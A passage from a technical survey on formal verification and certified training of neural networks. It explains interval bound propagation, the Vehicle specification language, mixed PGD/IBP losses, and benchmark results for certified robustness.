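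The rule is also stricter than it sounds. If two rooms each have both a person and an animal nearby, the rule applies in both directions, so neither room's mopping score can exceed the other's. A network that satisfies the rule must therefore give mopping the same score in all such rooms, however many children are present and whatever else differs.

The distance in the proof may not match the distance in the rule, either. Both formulas use a threshold of 0.1 on the scaled input to represent 0.6 metres. The distance to a child goes up to 6 metres and the distance to a person up to 5. If the scaling divides by the maximum, 0.1 means 0.6 metres for the child but only 0.5 metres for the person, and the proof leaves out a person between 0.5 and 0.6 metres away. If the scaling also subtracts the minimum, the thresholds become 0.96 metres for the child and 0.77 metres for the person, and the proof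 covers more than the rule requires.

As with counterexample-guided repair, nobody has shown that the loop always ends for neural networks. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that a large enough network can satisfy the property, and that results from learning theory make termination very likely. But those results limit how often a network errs on inputs drawn from some distribution, while verification allows no errors. The 30 successful runs by Zavatteri and colleagues are better evidence, though only for networks of this size.

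### One specification for training and proof

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues wrote the property separately for training and for verification. When a property is written twice, the two versions may not match, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as a general problem. Researchers have found such mismatches even with simple robustness properties.

The standard input format for verifiers, VNN-LIB, makes such mistakes easy. It has variables only for individual inputs and outputs, and the user has to negate a "for all" statement by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that robustness around one image takes a single line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

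*Vehicle* (2024) describes a language in which the user writes the property once, including its quantifiers. The compiler turns this text into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For example, the drone property that the output must lie between 0.184 and 0.19 can become two queries. In one, Marabou searches for an input in the region with an output below 0.184, and in the other, for one with an output above 0.19. The property holds if neither query has a solution.

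The Agda code matters because engineers usually want to prove something about a whole system, not just its network. For example, whether a vehicle stays on the road also depends on its steering and the laws of motion. An engineer can write a separate proof that covers these and takes the network's property as one of its assumptions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the export beyond Agda to other interactive theorem provers.

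Vehicle also handles properties that compare several runs of a network, such as standard robustness or the robot's second rule. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) presents the first algorithm for translating these properties automatically. Zavatteri and colleagues did the translation by hand, putting two copies of the network into the equations. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, so the proofs can take much longer.

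The training side has developed more slowly. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* noted in 2025 that Vehicle's training algorithm was not yet final. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues used the same formula for training and verification, but trained with their own software and used Vehicle only for the proofs. A shared specification prevents copying errors, but if the formula itself is wrong, the network will be trained on the wrong property and then proved to satisfy it.

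### Bounding the worst loss

Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole region, instead of the loss at a counterexample. The most common way to compute the bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2019.

IBP passes a box through the network instead of a single input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states the rule in terms of the centre μ of each interval and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b gives

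new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to the lower and upper ends of each interval.

For a single linear layer, the result is exact. In the earlier example with f(z) = 2z₁ − z₂, f is 0.8 at the centre of the square, and the radius of the output interval is 2 · 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. The output therefore lies between −0.1 and 1.7, and −0.1 is the true minimum.

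The bound becomes loose when several parts of a network depend on the same input. Take the function with the narrow dip, where a search can easily miss the violation:

f(z) = 0.2 + |z| − 15 · max(0, 0.1 − |z − 0.8|), for z between −1 and 1

IBP starts with the range of z and bounds each term in turn. The term |z| lies between 0 and 1. The distance |z − 0.8| lies between 0 and 1.8, so the maximum lies between 0 and 0.1, and 15 times the maximum lies between 0 and 1.5. IBP's lower bound on f is therefore 0.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.3.

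The true minimum is −0.5. IBP combines the smallest |z|, at z = 0, with the deepest point of the dip, at z = 0.8, although z can't take both values at once. If the property is f(z) ≥ 0, the true worst loss is 0.5, but a search that gets stuck at z = 0 returns a loss of 0, and IBP gives 1.3. The true worst loss is always at least the search result and at most the IBP result.

A loose bound can leave a true property unproved. If we replace 15 with 5, the dip only reaches down to 0.5. The minimum of f is now 0.2, at z = 0, so the property holds everywhere. But IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is too low to prove it.

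Splitting the interval solves this. Between −1 and 0.5, the dip has no effect, and IBP gives a minimum of 0.2. Between 0.5 and 1, |z| is at least 0.5, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property. Many verifiers use branch and bound, which is based on this idea. They often split on the two cases of a ReLU rather than on the input region, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

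Training on the bound also changes the function more than necessary. Let a be the trainable coefficient of the maximum. The bottom of the dip is at 1 − 0.1a, so the property holds whenever a is at most 10. But the IBP bound is 0.2 − 0.1a, so training must reduce a to 2 before the bound proves the property. If fitting the data requires a deep but harmless dip, the network loses most of it. This is one reason certified training reduces ordinary accuracy.

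In practice, the loosest bounds have worked best for training networks, even though tighter ones exist. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being smoother and more continuous, which makes them easier to minimise. After training, verifiers use tighter bounds for the final proof.

### Certified training for DL2's formulas

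Nearly all this work concerns one property, that the correct class scores highest throughout a small cube. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* leaves the combination with differentiable logic to future work, but DL2's losses seem well suited to it.

If interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an interval for every output over an input region, the loss of s ≤ t is at most max(highest s − lowest t, 0) in that region. DL2 combines these non-negative losses only by adding and multiplying them, so replacing each loss with its upper bound gives an upper bound on the total loss L(φ) for the whole region. If that bound is zero, the constraint φ holds everywhere in the region.

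For example, if dog lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and truck between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound on the loss of dog ≤ truck is zero, which proves the rule in that region.

Statements containing "or" would be harder to bound tightly. For example, "z ≤ 0.5 or z ≥ 0.5" is true for every z between 0 and 1, so its loss is always zero. But each half can have a loss of up to 0.5, so the bound on their product is 0.25. Splitting the interval at 0.5 brings the bound down to zero, but a property like the ACAS Xu one, with four alternatives and five inputs, might need many splits.

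### Using the search to decide where bounds should be tight

A search can show which part of a region matters most. *Certified Training* (Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a method called SABR, which first runs PGD to look for a bad input and then uses IBP to bound the loss in a small box around it instead of in the whole region. SABR becomes adversarial training if the box shrinks to a point, and ordinary certified training if it grows to fill the region.

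In the example with the deep dip, suppose the search finds z = 0.8 and the box runs from 0.75 to 0.85. Then |z| is at least 0.75 and the bound on the minimum is 0.2 + 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.55, close to the true −0.5. But if the search gets stuck at z = 0, IBP finds no violation in a box from −0.05 to 0.05, and SABR's loss is zero. The bound covers only the small box, so it proves nothing about the rest of the region.

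De Palma and colleagues keep the whole region but mix the two losses. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), they use a weight α between 0 and 1. One version, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss at the input PGD found) + α · (upper bound from IBP)

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 1.3 = 0.58 if the search finds the dip. If the search gets stuck at z = 0, the loss is still 0.13, so training continues to flatten the dip that the search missed. Another version, CC-IBP, mixes the network's outputs before computing the loss. If the search got stuck, CC-IBP would mix 0.2 and −1.3 into 0.05, which satisfies the property, so the DL2 loss would be zero. The published versions use cross-entropy instead, which never quite reaches zero.

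The mixed loss isn't an upper bound either, unless α is 1. These methods make networks easier to verify, but a verifier still has to supply the proof after training.

### What certified training achieves

De Palma (2026) compared networks trained on PGD counterexamples with networks trained on the CC-IBP loss. A penalty also kept the internal features of the CC-IBP networks close to those of the PGD-trained network, which served as their teacher. "Under attack" in the table is the share of images still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of searches. "Proved" is the share of the first 500 test images for which a verifier proved, within 600 seconds, that the correct class scores highest throughout the cube.

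| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
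| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The PGD-trained networks aren't necessarily less robust than those with certified training. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, the true share of robust images could be between about 1% and 73%, and the verifier can't narrow this range in the time allowed. For the CC-IBP network, the share is between about 64% and 71%. Certified training makes it possible to know how robust the network is, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly 7 points at this radius and by 23 points at the larger one.

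These ranges are approximate because the attack figures come from a different set of images. The first 500 images can be quite unrepresentative. On the small ImageNet pictures, the CC-IBP networks with teachers averaged 14.12% proved overall, but one of them had 5.6% proved on the first 500.

The teacher accounts for a small part of the result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding it raised CC-IBP's average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and its average proved share from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about one point and left the proved share practically unchanged.

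The choice of settings also affects such comparisons. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy against provable accuracy, and papers usually report one such trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the best trade-offs across the whole range, with 300 training trials per method and benchmark. Older methods did better than their published results. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods compared performed about equally well, and plain IBP from 2019 was still among the best choices for users who want higher ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

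They also found that researchers commonly choose these settings by looking at the test images. They did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with separate validation images, the results were worse every time. Each proof is valid regardless of how the settings were chosen, but choosing them on the test images overstates the share of new images for which users can expect a proof.

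### Building the property into the network

If a rule concerns only the outputs at a single input, the last layer can enforce it. The drone's second property requires an output between 0.184 and 0.19 in one region of the input space. Clipping the output to this range there makes a violation impossible, with no search and almost no computation. But the output may jump at the edge of the region, and a clipped output isn't necessarily a good one.

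*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* lists several layers that researchers have built for more complicated rules. CCN+ builds logical constraints into the output layer. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer computes exact probabilities for combinations of outputs that the rule allows. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer handles allowed sets made of separate pieces, as in the traffic-sign rule that a group's probability must be at most 2% or at least 98%. The Probabilistic Algebraic Layer covers non-convex algebraic constraints.

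Such a layer can't guarantee robustness, because it operates on the outputs for one input at a time, and robustness depends on how the outputs at different inputs compare. It also can't guarantee that the correct class scores highest, because a new input has no label.

Guaranteeing robustness by construction requires restricting every layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. When distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, changing each pixel by at most ε moves each score by at most ε. If the top score leads the second by more than 2ε, no such change can alter the prediction, and a single run of the network proves this. De Palma notes that networks of this type outperform ReLU networks with certified training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, restricting every layer limits which functions they can represent.

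Output layers can also satisfy an "if A then B" rule by making A false instead of making B true. Suppose the rule is "if cat ≥ 0.1, then dog ≥ frog" and the network outputs cat 0.12, dog 0.1 and frog 0.3. If we ignore the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, setting dog and frog both to 0.2 would move the output a distance of about 0.14, while lowering cat to just under 0.1 would move it only about 0.02. A layer that moves to the nearest allowed output would therefore lower cat. The rule then holds for every possible input, but the guarantee is partly vacuous because, for inputs like this one, the layer only makes the condition false.

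### Searching before and during a proof

Running a verifier on a property that PGD can refute in a fraction of a second wastes time. For the DL2-trained networks in the 2026 experiments, for example, the search with QLL's loss found counterexamples to the highest-score property near 76.9% of the test images, which would leave 23.1% for the verifier. With 10,000 test images and a limit of 30 seconds each, the verifier's maximum running time would fall from 83 hours to 19.

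Faster proof methods can also be tried before slower ones. When Kaulen and colleagues compared settings, they ran IBP first and used slower, tighter bounds only for images that IBP couldn't verify.

Branch-and-bound verifiers such as the one De Palma used also run attacks, and splitting a region can make these attacks more effective. In the example with the deep dip, a search that starts at 0.1 misses the violation. After the verifier splits the interval at 0.5, a search from the middle of the right half starts at 0.75, on the slope of the dip, and small steps lead to the violation.

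Zavatteri and colleagues suggest adding a loss for the property to the training step of their loop, so that fewer rounds end in a failed proof. DL2 could supply that loss. This seems promising for networks as small as theirs, which a verifier can usually check in seconds. For larger networks, the loss would probably need an IBP term as well. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that if a larger network were trained only on PGD counterexamples, the verifier would run out of time on nearly every image where an attack finds no counterexample.
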